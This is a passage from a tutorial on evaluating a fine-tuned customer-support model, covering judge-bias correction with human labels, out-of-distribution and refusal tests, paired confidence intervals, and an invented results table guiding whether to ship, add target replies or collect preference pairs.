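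A judge's results aren't necessarily safe to use directly, even if the judge agrees closely with people. Suppose a trained model and its baseline are equally good, and a judge agrees with people on 95% of 1,000 comparisons, but all its errors favour the trained model. The measured win rate will be 55%, with a Wilson interval of 52% to 58%, which wrongly indicates an improvement.

Arawjo recommends correcting the judge with a random sample of human labels, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

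$$\text{judge's average on all replies} + \text{average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample}$$

Suppose the judge passes 84% of 1,000 replies. On a random 100 of them, it passes 82 and the agents pass 74, a difference of 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 84% − 8% = 76%. The agents must label a random sample, because replies picked for being easy or interesting would give the wrong correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

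### Tests beyond the target set

The 200 new messages cover ordinary support work, but training can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. The team needs at least four more kinds of test.

- **New topics.** The team tries subjects absent from the target set, such as customs charges or business accounts.
- **Cases where the behaviour should not appear.** A request to summarise a meeting shouldn't get an apology, and a customer whose tracking record is empty shouldn't get a delivery date.
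- **General ability.** A few hundred questions on mathematics, code and reading would reveal the kind of damage that DITTO did to one author's model.
- **Refusals.** The team checks for both errors, granting claims that it should refuse and refusing requests that it should grant, and includes some harmless requests outside support work.

The training cases shouldn't resemble these tests too closely, because training on similar cases can raise the test score without improving results on separate audits. To find unanticipated side effects, the team could borrow a prompt from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). With this prompt, a language model reads a training set and predicts how a model trained on it would behave on unrelated prompts, including changes in persona, vocabulary, format and refusals. It must tie each prediction to a concrete feature of the data,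 and the team can turn the plausible predictions into tests.

### Ship, repair or collect pairs

The team fine-tunes a model on its 24 replies and runs the comparisons. Every model's prompt includes the tracking record and the claims policy. All figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Right decision and facts, of 200 | Correct refusals, of 30 | Out-of-place apologies, of 100 | General questions right, of 500 |
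|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 118 | 20 | 3 | 412 |
| Untrained, 24 replies in the prompt | 150 | 22 | 6 | 409 |
| Trained on 24 random examples | 120 | 19 | 3 | 410 |
| Trained on the style control | 121 | 18 | 19 | 408 |
| Trained on the target replies | 158 | 21 | 21 | 407 |

All the models answered the same 200 messages, which include the 30 refusal cases, so the team can compare the models message by message. The trained model was right on 49 messages that the style control got wrong, and the reverse happened on 12. The trained model's advantage is between 11 and 26 percentage points by the Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired results like these. Repeated training runs differ by a standard deviation of only two points, so the content of the target replies mattered.

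Training has no clear advantage over putting the replies in the prompt. The trained model was right on 20 messages that the prompted one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 12, so the trained model could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 10 points better. It also apologises in 21 of the 100 cases that don't call for an apology. The style control does this almost as often, which suggests that the replies' tone is the cause.

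Refusals are the serious problem. The trained model correctly refused 21 of 30 claims (interval 52% to 83%), about as many as the untrained model. The team added eight more refusals to the target set and retrained, but correct refusals on its earlier 200 messages rose only from 20 to 21 of 30.

It then samples eight more replies to each of the nine claims the model wrongly granted. For seven of the claims, at least two of the eight replies refuse correctly. Two agents, working separately, pick the same reply as better in 38 of 40 comparisons. The model can therefore write the right reply, and the agents usually agree on which reply is better, but adding target replies hasn't made the model choose the right one reliably. Real preference pairs provide the comparison between better and worse replies that target replies lack.

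| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model beats the controls, and side effects are small | Ship it |
| Errors concentrate in kinds of message that the set lacks | Add target replies |
| The model does no better than the style control | Rewrite the set, or build pairs that differ only in the decision |
| Nearly every sampled reply is wrong | Supply the missing facts or write new targets, since there is no good reply to choose |
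| Agents disagree about which reply is better | Settle the policy before collecting more data |
| Good and bad replies both appear, agents agree on which is better, and more targets don't help | Collect real pairs |
| The model's replies match or beat the targets in blind comparisons | Collect real pairs |

In the last case, we can no longer assume the target replies are better, and only a person can judge which reply is.

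The team decides to ship the untrained model with the 24 replies in its prompt, but only to draft answers that an agent checks. Agents still handle claims without the model, and they collect preference pairs by choosing between sampled replies to real claims. They favour pairs in which one reply makes the right decision and the other is almost right.

The 30 refusal cases have now influenced the team's decisions, so the next model should be tested on new ones. For the lower end of the interval to reach 95%, that model would have to get 73 out of 73 right. A random sample would need nearly 500 messages to include that many, so the team should search its records for claims that call for a refusal.
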